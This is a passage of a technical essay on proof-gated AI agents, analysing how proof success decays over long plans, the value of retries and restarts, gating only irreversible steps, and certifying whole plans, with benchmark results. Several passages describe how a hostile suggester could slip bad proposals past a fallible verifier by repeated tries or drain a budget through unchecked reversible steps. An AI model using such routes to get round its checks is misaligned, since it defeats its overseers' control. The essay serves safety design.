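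Mittal's projections to longer tasks show how much the order of averaging matters. The paper starts from an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42 per cent at 8 steps and 24 per cent at 100, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2 per cent. The published numbers make sense if Mittal projected success for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, so that a few nearly perfect combinations raised the average. This would be the Beta effect in real data, and the 24 per cent would not describe a typical agent's chance of success.

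One error can also make another more likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that a step off the usual route to a solution makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. These results have limited bearing on missed proofs, because a refused action leaves the world unchanged. Missed proofs should therefore cluster mainly because they share a cause or a budget.

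Program verification offers data closer to missed proofs. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write the annotations that an automatic verifier needs to prove a program correct. The best model succeeded on 68 per cent of more than 750 programs. Success fell as the programs and the required annotations got longer, so difficulty varied from task to task. Success rose when the models could try again after reading the verifier's error messages. The models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the 68 per cent is of historical interest only.

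### How much a retry is worth

If a missed proof is not final and the agent may make r independent attempts at each step, a step gets its proof with chance

1 − (1 − p)^r.

Three attempts at p = 0.9 raise the rate for a step to 0.999 and the chance of finishing a 50-step plan from 0.005 to 0.95. This costs little, because most steps need only one attempt and the average is 1.11. The number of attempts the agent must allow also grows very slowly with the plan. To keep the chance of a miss anywhere in the plan below δ, it is enough to allow

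r = ln(n/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

attempts per step, rounded up. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this comes to three attempts for 50 steps, four for 500 and five for 5,000. If attempts really were independent, the decay would hardly be worth worrying about.

Missed proofs are often not independent. A prover that searches in a fixed order from the same starting point will miss the same proof every time. If a prover makes random choices, its attempts are independent only when each uses fresh randomness. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) studies search programs whose random choices depend on one another, and proves that in some cases no rule for restarting will ever make the search finish. Restarting resets the program, but its next random choices still depend on the earlier ones.

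A failed attempt is also evidence that the step is hard. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent, based on GPT-4, whose edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after one failed edit. The formula for independent attempts would have badly overestimated this agent's chance of success after a failure.

The next table shows how much this matters for a 50-step plan in which 90 per cent of first attempts succeed. In the second column of results, each step has its own chance of success p, drawn from the Beta(9,1) distribution and fixed for all attempts at that step. In the third, 2 per cent of steps have no proof, and each attempt at any other step succeeds with chance 0.918.

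| Attempts allowed per step | All steps equally hard | Steps vary in difficulty | 2% of steps have no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.400 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.796 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.363 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.364 |

Variation in difficulty between steps doesn't matter when the agent has only one attempt, but it makes retries less effective because the steps left to retry are mostly hard ones. After three attempts, one step in 220 still lacks a proof, compared with one in 1,000 if all steps were equally hard.

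The damage is much worse if many steps have a tiny chance of success. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that if the density of the success chance p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−α). This is far slower than the exponential fall in any single problem's chance of remaining unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same explanation for the results of language models' repeated attempts at mathematical problems.

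Meir and colleagues report that α is usually below 1 for language models. When it is, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite, and the number of attempts the agent must allow at each step of a long plan of n steps grows in proportion to n^(1/α) instead of the logarithm of n. If α is one half, a plan ten times as long needs a hundred times as many attempts per step.

Their remedy is to try every problem once before retrying any failures. They prove that this solves the most problems for a given number of attempts. It would suit the agent with 100 unrelated invoices, which could pay the easy ones first. It doesn't help an agent that needs a proof for step 12 before it can start step 13, unless the agent can propose a different action for step 12.

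The values in the last column of the table have an upper limit, however many attempts are made. If a share u of steps has no proof, because the statement is false or the theory too weak, a plan of n steps has at most a (1 − u)^n chance of finishing by retries alone. With u at 2 per cent and 50 steps, that is 0.36. Only a different statement or stronger axioms can help with the unprovable steps. The limit assumes that these steps are scattered at random. If they all belong to the 2 per cent of tasks for which the theory is too weak, the other 98 per cent of plans can still finish.

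Retries also use up time that later steps may need. In the household games, Lin and colleagues found that after a first error the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60 per cent of runs but completed the task in only 10 per cent. They attribute this to the steps it spent undoing the damage. A gated agent has no damage to undo, but retrying a difficult proof still leaves it less time for the rest of the plan.

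### Long searches and restarts

An agent with a fixed time budget for each step must also decide whether to continue a search or restart it. This matters most when search times are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long searches are much more common than the typical search time would suggest. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues showed that randomised programs for combinatorial problems often have heavy-tailed search times. The same program may solve a problem quickly on one run but get stuck for a very long time on another because of a few unlucky early choices.

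Restarts can help a lot when search times vary widely between attempts. Suppose a search has an even chance of finding a proof within one minute and otherwise takes 1,000 minutes. An agent that lets each search run to its end needs about 500 minutes on average, while one that restarts after every minute needs two. With a limit of ten minutes per step, one long search gives p = 0.5 and ten short ones give p = 0.999. Restarting therefore raises the chance of finishing a 50-step plan from almost zero to 95 per cent.

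*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a program that has a one in a hundred chance of stopping within a second and otherwise runs forever. If it is restarted every second, it stops after 100 seconds on average.

Restarts do harm when every search needs a long time. If a proof always takes 40 minutes to find, an agent that restarts after 30 will never find it. The best cutoff therefore depends on how search times are distributed. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when this distribution is known, the best policy is to restart every run after the same amount of time. For an unknown distribution, they gave a universal schedule, with runs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 units of time and so on. Its average search time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that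 solvers for logical satisfiability problems use these techniques.

The guarantee applies to a search with no time limit. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out that it does not mean more successes within a limited budget. Suppose a proof always takes eight minutes to find and the agent has ten. A single uninterrupted search finds it, but the universal schedule, counted in minutes, reaches its first eight-minute run only after 24 minutes of shorter ones, so the agent misses the proof. Since a proof-gated agent usually has a deadline, it would do better to learn how long its searches take than to rely on the universal schedule.

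### Retries when the verifier makes mistakes

Retrying is much safer with a proof checker than with a fallible checker. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a gate that decides when one step of a task is complete and the next can begin. The gate is normally an AI model that looks at camera images. For one experiment, they replaced it with an artificial gate whose error rates they could set, and did 252 training runs on three tasks.

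With a perfect gate, the robots succeeded in 94.0 per cent of tests. Success fell to 66.0 per cent when the gate rejected 30 per cent of completed steps, and to 21.8 per cent when it accepted 30 per cent of incomplete steps. After a false rejection, the step stays open and the gate can still approve it. A false acceptance moves the robot on before it is ready and rewards it for doing so. These errors occurred while the robots were learning, so the figures do not apply to an agent that is already trained. The drop to 66.0 per cent still suggests that false rejections can substantially reduce success even when the gate can approve the step later.

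Checking more often can even lower the success rate. With the image-based gate, robots on one set of tasks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time when the gate checked every 16 steps and 31.4 per cent when it checked every 128. Zhang and colleagues suspect that frequent checks gave the gate more chances to accept a step too early, but they did not count the individual errors.

A verifier that wrongly accepts a bad proposal one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent tries, so an untrusted suggester could get almost anything past it by asking often enough. But if the theory is sound, a proof checker rejects a false target theorem however many times the suggester tries. The designer of a proof-gated agent can therefore decide how many retries to allow based on how much time and computing power they take.

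## Requiring proofs only at irreversible steps

The decay argument assumes that every step of a plan needs its own proof. In the earlier example of moving 100 tables of company records, the agent gets all 100 proofs only 0.6 per cent of the time at p = 0.95. But copying a table does little harm while the old system keeps running and the agent can delete the copy. Only the switchover is hard to reverse. If the agent needed a proof only for that step, it would finish 95 per cent of the time with the same prover.

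The one remaining proof must show that all 100 tables arrived intact, with no earlier checks to rely on, so it may be harder to find than any of the proofs it replaces. But even if p for the switchover fell to 0.5, the agent would finish more than 80 times as often as before.

### The false-veto proposition

Abrich makes the argument in general form, for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. Suppose a checker examines each of T steps and wrongly rejects a good step with probability at least ε, independently each time. In a run with no mistakes, the chance of at least one false veto is then at least

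1 − (1 − ε)^T,

which is 72 per cent for ε = 0.05 and T = 25. This is the formula p^n again, with 1 − ε in place of p. Now suppose the checker examines only the K steps that commit the agent to something, such as submitting a form or sending a message, and wrongly rejects each with probability α. The chance of a false veto becomes

1 − (1 − α)^K ≤ Kα.

Abrich estimates that typical office workflows have 15 to 60 actions, of which one to three are commits. With two commits and α = 0.05, the chance of a false veto is just under 10 per cent.

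According to the proposition, this saving also does not reduce safety. If the unchecked steps leave the outside state unchanged, any error in the final state must have entered at a commit, where the checker could have caught it.

How much an agent gains from having to prove only its irreversible steps depends on where its misses occur. Suppose a plan has 23 navigation steps, each with a 0.999 chance of getting a proof, and two commits, each with a 0.6 chance. The agent finishes 35 per cent of its plans if it must prove every step and 36 per cent if it must prove only the commits. A proof-gated agent could easily see a gain this small, because proving something about opening a page is usually easier than proving something about sending money.

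Checks that never reject a valid step need not be limited to irreversible steps. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands and found that it rejected 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. At that rate, a plan of 25 independent valid commands would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false veto. But every false veto came from one check, which compared a command's options with incomplete help texts. The checks on syntax and on whether the program exists made no false vetoes and still caught half of all errors, so an agent could run them at every step without false vetoes adding up.

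### Steps that change more than they seem to

The assumption about unchecked steps can fail in ordinary software. Suppose a hospital's fax system marks a fax as read when anyone opens it and removes it from the list that staff work through. An agent opens 20 faxes to find one referral, then saves the referral correctly. The gate checks the save and allows it. The other 19 faxes have disappeared from the list, but no check at the save would find anything wrong with the saved record.

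*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives real examples. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Restoring a file from a saved copy can erase what a colleague has written since. Deleting a message does not undo its disclosure to anyone who has read it.

Even fetching a web page can leak data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs that included 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action. A rule that required approval only before writes would have stopped the agent at 18 of those actions. A rule that also covered web requests made after the agent had read data would have stopped it at all 29, with only nine more requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. In these runs, the added protection justified a slightly larger K.

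It is not obvious how large K is in practice. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences. But people disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and moved 67 to a less reversible class while leaving 75 unchanged.

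If the number of commits K grows in proportion to the plan length T, the chance of finishing still decays, but more slowly. With one commit in every 20 steps and p = 0.95, a 1,000-step plan has 50 commits and a 7.7 per cent chance of finishing.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) also requires that the agent be able to guarantee a return to that state at a cost of at most k, whatever happens on the way.

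In Canonaco and colleagues' shopping example, an agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order after the item has shipped costs 10 for the return and at least 2 more to find the item and put it back in the cart. The item may also become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again, so an order can count as reversible in principle even though no finite budget covers the worst case. They suggest asking a person to approve such actions, and a proof-gated agent could require a proof for them instead.

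### What CommitJIT achieved

Abrich's wrapper, CommitJIT, lets an agent navigate freely and concentrates its checks on commits. Before a commit, CommitJIT checks that names and amounts come from authorised documents and that the action fits a table of policies. Afterwards, it reads the saved record back. If the record is wrong, the agent gets a list of the differences and up to two chances to repair them before a person takes over. The checks use rules and classifiers, not proofs, and reading the record back comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

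The experiments measure silent errors, which are runs reported as successful even though the result was wrong or broke a policy, and verified completions, which are runs correctly reported as successful.

| Benchmark | Runs in each condition | Silent errors, without → with CommitJIT | Verified completions, without → with CommitJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERPBench (business software) | 16 | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |
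| OS-Harm (computer misuse and mistakes) | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| HealthAdminBench, 26 tasks with two models | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
| HealthAdminBench, all tasks | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
| MedHarnessBench (clinical work) | 12 | 91.7% → 0% | 8.3% → 0% |

The rise on ERPBench is two more completed runs out of 16, which could easily be chance. The 52 HealthAdminBench runs are the administrative work described earlier, where verified completions fell because the wrapper handed 17 correct runs to a person. But the agents left the correct result in 23 runs with the wrapper, compared with 20 without it. CommitJIT confirmed nothing on MedHarnessBench because it can check that an agent saved a note but not whether the clinical judgment in the note is right.

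Part of the problem was that the wrapper lacked the clinics' rules. When CommitJIT learned rules from ten demonstrations, silent errors on 50 insurance appeals fell from 62 to 2 per cent, but verified completions also fell, from 38 to 20 per cent. When a simulated person answered a question in about one run in three, verified completions rose back to 32 per cent and silent errors rose to 10 per cent. Checking fewer steps does not supply a missing policy, just as it does not supply a missing axiom.

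All these results compare CommitJIT with no gate, so they cannot show that checking commits is better than checking every step. Abrich tested that separately, but the evidence is weak. In eight runs on a shop's administration pages, a critic at every step left three silent errors and needed 59 model calls, while checks at commits left one silent error and needed 11 calls. But no agent completed its task with either method.

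The larger test used 120 recorded desktop runs, 63 of them clean and 57 with silent failures. A vision model that checked every step vetoed all 63 clean runs, which fits the proposition. Checking only at commits vetoed between 11 and 24 of them, depending on the calibration, but caught only 15 to 20 of the 57 failures. The every-step check caught all 57, but only by rejecting every run. Before calibration, the commit check vetoed a larger share of the clean runs than of the failed ones. A checker that can barely tell good runs from bad will make fewer false vetoes if it checks fewer steps, so the drop in false vetoes is weak evidence about how a working checker would perform.

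Abrich is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services built on it. The second version of the paper also retracted a claim that the wrapper prevented duplicate records after a crash. The unwrapped agents in the original comparison could not read the text on the page, and once they could, they made no duplicates either.

### When a check falls on a necessary step

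*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides independent support for checking only consequential actions. It tested a simulated airline's customer-service agent with four fixed rules that checked only calls changing a booking. With the old model GPT-4o mini, the rules raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 trials, and a repeat with 750 new trials showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. The booking tools carried out forbidden changes without an error message, so blocking such a change often saved a task that would otherwise have failed.

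Nearly all of the benefit came from a rule about cancellations, which refused 161 calls, all correctly. A rule about baggage refused 42 calls, but 40 of those were changes the correct solution required. Keeping K small doesn't help much if one of the K checks nearly always rejects a step the task needs.

A correct refusal doesn't guarantee progress either. On one task, the agent kept triggering the same refusal instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five trials even though each refusal included a reason. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate on write calls that discards a rejected proposal, gives the agent feedback and allows a fixed number of revisions. A revision limit would have ended the loop sooner, but the agent would still have needed to find another plan.

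### A planner that verifies only what it cannot undo

The clearest comparison between checking every action and checking only irreversible ones comes from a lunar rover design. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans repairs and deliveries at a simulated base. The rover's control program classifies two operations as irreversible: removing a module from a live power unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks into place.

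The program marks each relevant fact as true, false or undecided. It allows a reversible action unless one of the action's preconditions is known to be false. It allows an irreversible action only when every precondition is known to be true. If any are undecided, it first finds the set of measurements that would settle them with the least effort.

Huang and colleagues prove that the rover then never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, however bad the planner or the inventory records are. This holds because only measurements can change what the program marks as true or false, so the planner's claims have no effect on those marks. If the measurements are right, everything marked true is true, including every precondition of an irreversible action. The theorem also assumes that actions change only what their descriptions list and that nothing else changes between the last reading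 and the action. It is a single proof about the control program. Individual actions rely on sensor readings, whereas a strict proof gate would require a proof for each one.

In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the rover took no irreversible action on a false precondition. A stricter program that verified the preconditions of every action also took none. A permissive program that allowed any action whose preconditions were not known to be false failed in about 7 per cent of trials. So in this setting, checking the reversible actions added no safety.

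The strict program did add delay. In a more detailed simulation with a language model as planner, the selective and strict programs each ran three times on each of nine missions, and each succeeded in 25 of 27 runs. Compared with the fastest successful run on the same mission, the median run took 1.10 times as long under the selective program and 1.50 times as long under the strict one. The measurements themselves were quick. Most of the delay came from other actions around them, and the median run had 32 physical actions under the strict program, compared with 24 under the selective one.

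The strict program also lost the plan altogether in 328 of its 21,000 trials because the planner used up its allowance of calls, nearly always while the rover had not confirmed what its gripper held. The rover needed an empty gripper to read a label. To empty the gripper, it needed a support that it had confirmed was free, but confirming this required reading a label. The selective program could try putting the item down without that confirmation. Requiring verification before every step can therefore make a plan impossible, which is worse than the gradual loss that p^n describes.

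However, the theorem does not protect against a wrong label. The program labels picking up and placing objects as reversible, because the rover can normally put back what it has picked up. But the rover dropped an item ten times in 196 such operations, and it could not pick anything up from the ground. Five of its 58 detailed runs ended with an item out of reach, even though the theorem held in all five.

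### What the unchecked steps cost

Letting an agent take reversible steps without proof can make the remaining proofs easier to find. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) requires a certificate for irreversible actions but lets an agent stage reversible changes and inspect them first. The certificate is statistical and requires the action to be safe under every interpretation of the evidence that the agent has not yet ruled out. In the paper's simulator, an agent that could not look anything up fell back on a safe default in 52.8 per cent of episodes and completed 44.7 per cent of tasks. A single well-chosen query raised completion to 95.1 per cent. Each episode had only three to six interpretations, so real tasks would be harder, but the benefit of gathering information before an irreversible action should carry over to proofs.

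The agent cannot get back the time it spends on reversible steps. In one lunar delivery, the rover had to read a label before the handover, which takes 5.7 seconds. But it had already picked up the cargo, so it had to put the cargo down, read the label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. In another mission, approval from Earth took 308.5 seconds, and the request had to go out by 616.5 seconds, before Earth set. In one of three runs, the planner didn't propose the request until 723.5 seconds, so the rover could only hold.

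Such losses weaken Fallenstein and Soares's guarantee that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. If an agent takes m unchecked steps and can lose up to c on each, including what it takes to undo the step, it may end up worse off than under the default by up to mc. The next target theorem does not count this loss, because it compares the proposed action with the default from the present state, after the time or money has been spent.

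If the suggester is merely fallible, a designer can weigh the cost of missed proofs against the cost of unchecked mistakes. Suppose a plan is worth 200 euros more than the default and a good step has a 95 per cent chance of being proved. If a missed proof ends the plan, requiring one costs about 10 euros on average. A reversible step that goes wrong 2 per cent of the time and costs 12 euros to undo loses only 24 cents on average, so it should run unchecked. A payment that goes astray equally often and loses 5,000 euros each time costs 100 euros on average, so it should require a proof.

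A hostile suggester could propose the bad step every time, placing and cancelling orders until the fees used up the budget. A small trusted counter can prevent this by adding up the worst-case loss from every unchecked step and blocking any step that would take the total above a fixed amount B. If those worst-case losses are correct, the agent does at most B worse than its default. For the family's trip, B might be 20 euros in cancellation fees.

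## Certifying the whole plan before acting

Checking only the irreversible steps works best when they come last, as when a company copies all its records before switching to a new system. Other plans begin with the irreversible step. A town replacing a bridge on the same site must demolish the old one first, and has no bridge until the new one opens.

### The half-finished bridge

Suppose the old bridge is worth 0.5 to the town, a new one 0.9 and a gap in the road 0.1. The default at every step is to do nothing. To start the demolition, the agent needs a proof that demolishing is at least as good as leaving the bridge alone. But the value of demolishing depends on what the agent does next, and it can't build anything without further proofs. If q is the chance that all the later steps get theirs, demolition is worth

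0.9q + 0.1(1 − q),

which reaches 0.5 only if q is at least one half. In general, if the half-finished state is worse than the default, the target theorem for the first step is true only if

q ≥ (V_default − V_half) / (V_plan − V_half),

where V_half is the value of the half-finished plan.

To prove this, the agent would need a lower bound on q, so it would have to prove something about how well its own suggester will perform. Fallenstein and Soares's design assumes nothing about the suggester, so the only bound available is zero. The theorem is then provable only if the half-finished state is no worse than the default or the agent already has the later proofs. A designer could derive a better bound by adding a statistical model of the suggester to the theory, but the gate's safety would then depend on the one component it was designed not to rely on.

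A careless designer might write a model in which the new bridge always follows the demolition. The proof of the first step would be valid in that model, but the model would describe an agent with no gate. With 20 steps and p = 0.95, the real agent finishes the new bridge 36 per cent of the time, misses the first proof and keeps the old bridge 5 per cent of the time, and leaves a gap 59 per cent of the time. Its average result is 0.41, which is worse than doing nothing. A gate that checks clauses instead of comparing values can produce the same outcome with a valid proof at every step if none of the clauses mentions traffic.

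If the river has room for two bridges, the town can instead change the plan and build the new bridge beside the old one, so that a missed proof wastes money but still leaves people a way across. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, calls a plan "abortable" if the agent can readily switch to having very little net effect on the world. His example is an AI that paints a car pink by making self-replicating nanomachines. Switching off the AI might not stop the machines it has already made, so an abortable plan would have to build them with an abort instruction in mind. Similarly, doing nothing becomes a bad default once the town demolishes the old bridge.

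### One theorem for the whole plan

If the plan can't be made abortable, the agent can collect all the proofs before it touches the bridge. Let V(s, π) be the expected utility of carrying out the complete plan π from the present state s with no further gate, and V(s, d) the expected utility of following the fallback policy. The whole-plan theorem is

V(s, π) ≥ V(s, d).

The suggester submits π with a proof of this statement, and the verifier checks the proof once. If the proof passes, the agent carries out the whole plan. Otherwise, it takes the default. This needs no new kind of gate because Fallenstein and Soares count the agent's resulting internal state as part of its action. Turning into a machine that carries out π is therefore a single action.

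Suppose the proof for the bridge consists of 20 lemmas, one for each step, and the agent has a 0.95 chance of finding each. It still gets a complete proof only 36 per cent of the time, but in the other 64 per cent the old bridge stays up. The average result is 0.64, compared with 0.41 for the agent that demolished the old bridge first and looked for the remaining proofs later.

The agent can also try to prove the lemmas in any order. If it is nearly certain to prove 19 of them and has an even chance of proving the other, it should try the doubtful one first, which saves 19 searches half the time. An agent that proves each step just before taking it would discover the missing proof only on reaching that step.

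The decay with length remains. A proof made of 100 independent lemmas still succeeds with chance p^100, or 0.6 per cent at p = 0.95. The number of lemmas need not equal the number of steps, however. If a plan has 100 steps of only five kinds, five general lemmas may cover it, and the chance rises to 77 per cent. (Keeping such lemmas for later plans is a separate remedy.)

### Choosing among plans

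A failed proof attempt uses only the town's computing time, so the suggester can try another design. The formula for retries then applies to whole plans instead of single steps. Trying ten independent 20-step plans instead of one raises the chance of at least one proof from 36 to 99 per cent. With 100 steps, the agent needs 169 plans on average. If it drops each plan at the first missing lemma, it makes about 3,360 searches, as many attempts as the agent that undid its work and started again after every miss. But all its failures happen before it acts, so it demolishes the bridge only once. Since any certified plan will do, the agent can also follow Meir and colleagues' rule and try every plan once before persisting with a difficult one.

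The gain shrinks if the plans share lemmas. Suppose ten plans each need 20 lemmas, ten of which are the same in every plan, such as the lemma that the river bed can bear a pier. Without retries, the chance that at least one plan gets a proof is at most 60 per cent, the chance of proving all ten shared lemmas. If the theory is too weak to prove one of them, adding more plans that need it won't help at all.

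There is some evidence from software that agents can prove more by choosing a simpler design. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications to prove. The agents had to prove that the code met the specifications, working with existing code in one mode and writing their own in the other. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that still behaved correctly. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 for the original code. A proof-gated agent might likewise build a simpler bridge because it can prove more about that design.

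Letting agents write their own code didn't help overall. Of 172 agent-project pairs, 13 succeeded only when the agent wrote the code and 17 only when it was given the code. Agents settled on their code early, and when they got stuck they kept working on the proofs instead of changing the code. Trying many plans requires a suggester that drops a plan when its proof gets stuck.

A long search for a plan that can be certified is also more likely than a single attempt to end with a harmful one. Suppose one plan in 200 is harmful in a way the model leaves out, and such plans are easy to certify because nothing in the model counts against them. Of 1,000 candidates, all five harmful plans pass, along with about six of the 995 good ones if each needs 100 lemmas. Nearly half the certified plans are then harmful, even though every proof is valid. The harder it is to certify good plans, the more the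 search favors plans whose harms the model leaves out.

### Plans that depend on what the agent will observe

When the agent knows the starting state and the effect of every action, checking a fixed sequence is easy, because one can simulate it. Finding the sequence is much harder, and uncertainty makes it harder still. Researchers on planning distinguish three problems:

| Problem | What the plan must do | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
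|---|---|---|
| Classical | Reach the goal from a known state by actions with known effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Conformant | Reach the goal by a fixed sequence whatever the unknown facts are, without observing anything | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent | Reach the goal by choosing actions according to partial observations | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

A PSPACE problem needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of its description. The memory can grow exponentially for an EXPSPACE problem, and the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential for a 2-EXPTIME problem. Tom Bylander proved the classical result in 1994, and Jussi Rintanen proved the contingent one in 2004. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) credits the conformant result to Haslum and Jonsson and to Rintanen.

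Conformant planning is hard because the agent must keep track of every state it might be in. Five yes-or-no facts allow 32 states, which form 2^32, or about four billion, possible sets for the agent to track. A shortest plan never passes through the same set twice, but this limit still allows billions of steps.

Checking a given conformant plan is easier than finding one, but it isn't always easy. With 30 unknown facts, a plan must work from about a billion starting states. A single state where it fails is enough to refute it, but confirming that there is no such state may require a proof. The proof can be short if a general argument exists, for example that the level of the river doesn't matter because the piers stand on rock. But unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most experts believe they aren't, some correct plans have no short proof in any system. So an agent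 could have a good plan and a strong enough theory and still miss the proof because it is too long.

*A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) shows a similar gap between checking a plan and finding one. Its logic can express that a given branching plan works, but the paper leaves open whether the logic can express that a working branching plan exists.

These are worst-case results, and a real bridge may be far from the worst case. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) presents an algorithm that handles large sets of states in a compact form instead of one by one and finds a shortest plan whenever a plan exists. Also, the suggester does the search, so the verifier only has to check the proof.

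An agent that proves each step when it reaches it can use what it has already observed. Suppose a plan has ten yes-or-no observations, each followed by an action that needs a lemma. The step-by-step agent needs ten lemmas, one for each action it takes. An agent that certifies a complete policy before acting may need a lemma for every possible history, or 2,046 in total. If each lemma is proved with probability p = 0.99, the step-by-step agent gets all its proofs 90 per cent of the time, and the agent that certifies the whole policy does so about once in a billion attempts. If the situation after each action is the same whatever the observation was, the complete policy needs only 20 lemmas, and the chance of proving them all is 82 per cent.

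A whole-plan theorem about expected utility doesn't have to cover every branch. In the bridge example, a plan that might leave a gap in the road still beats the default if the chance of a gap is no more than one half. The agent can leave a branch without a plan if it can prove that the branch is rare enough. It can't do this if the gate requires certain clauses to hold in every possible state.

The agent can also drill into the river bed first, so that the proof has to cover only one kind of ground. A whole-plan proof must still account for everything that might change during the two years of construction, because it has to remain valid until the bridge opens.

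### Provable parts and provable wholes

The best available evidence on long proofs comes from program verification. A program resembles a plan for a computer, its specification states what the plan must achieve, and the proof must cover every input. But a computer follows the rules of its programming language almost perfectly, while rivers and contractors follow a model less closely. So program proofs can suggest how often agents find long proofs, but not how often those proofs describe the world correctly.

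*Vero* offers the most direct test of the formula p^n. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications when it wrote the code itself, and it completed 27 of the 43 projects, or 63 per cent. Ye and colleagues count a project as complete only if the agent has proved every specification, which is also what a whole-plan theorem would require. The average project has 63 specifications. If misses were independent, the agent would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. The formula predicts a higher completion rate for smaller projects, but even if every project had only four specifications, it would predict 58 per cent, which is still below the agent's actual rate.

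The misses were evidently concentrated in a few projects. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, and Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications typically depended on the same few missing invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a computation. Because the misses had a common cause, just retrying each specification would probably not have finished those projects.

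Proofs that build on many earlier lemmas are harder to find. *Vero* measured the length of the chain of helper lemmas that each specification needed in one complete solution. In the other runs where agents wrote their own code, they proved 83.9 per cent of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas, but only 50.6 per cent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, found a similar trend in 500 statements from 23 verification projects in Lean. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41.0 per cent when the researchers gave it the definitions and lemmas it needed. By the length of the longest chain of definitions and lemmas behind a statement, its success fell from 38.0 per cent for chains of up to three to 21.1 per cent for chains of seven or more. (All the rates by chain length are below the overall 41.0 per cent, so they can't come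 from the same count, but the success rate also fell with chain length when the model saw the full project.)

Newer models have exceeded the 41 per cent. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on a 100-task subset in which they can also see all the earlier lemmas in the same file. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 65 of these tasks. Newer models using the ordinary coding tools Claude Code and Codex solved 93 to 100, or 82 to 89 under a stricter rule that allows only Lean's standard axioms. A proof gate should use the stricter count, because some of the other solutions relied on lemmas in the original projects that had unproved gaps.

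Lwin also reports a proof of about 28,600 lines in 233 files, written by GPT-6 Astra with strategic guidance from a person. If the agent had had only one attempt at each file, with a 0.95 chance of success, the whole proof would have succeeded about six times in a million. But the agent could keep working on each file until it passed, and nothing in the world depended on the proof in the meantime. The proof's length meant that it needed more time and help, which is acceptable when a plan can wait for its proof.

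Someone must also decide how to divide a long proof. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, using 849 tasks from verified systems software, such as operating systems and storage. Human experts had used helper lemmas in 460 of them. When the models could see the statements of those lemmas, but not their proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 92 per cent of the 460 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 71 per cent. Without the lemmas, they succeeded on 87 and 57 per cent. Opus 4.5 then cost an average of 52 dollars a task, compared with about 14 dollars over the full set of 849 with lemmas. In the hardest project, where the human proofs used long chains of lemmas, it proved only 41 per cent of the tasks without them.

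Yang and colleagues attribute many of the failures in that project to invariants that a prover must strengthen before it can prove them. In the family's travel budget, for example, knowing that the agent has spent at most 2,000 euros isn't enough to prove that this will still be true after the next step, since an old booking may fall due. The stronger claim that money spent plus money promised is at most 2,000 euros does stay true, because paying a bill moves money from promised to spent without changing the total. A prover that tries only the original claim may never find a proof, however many attempts it makes.

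### The interface between parts

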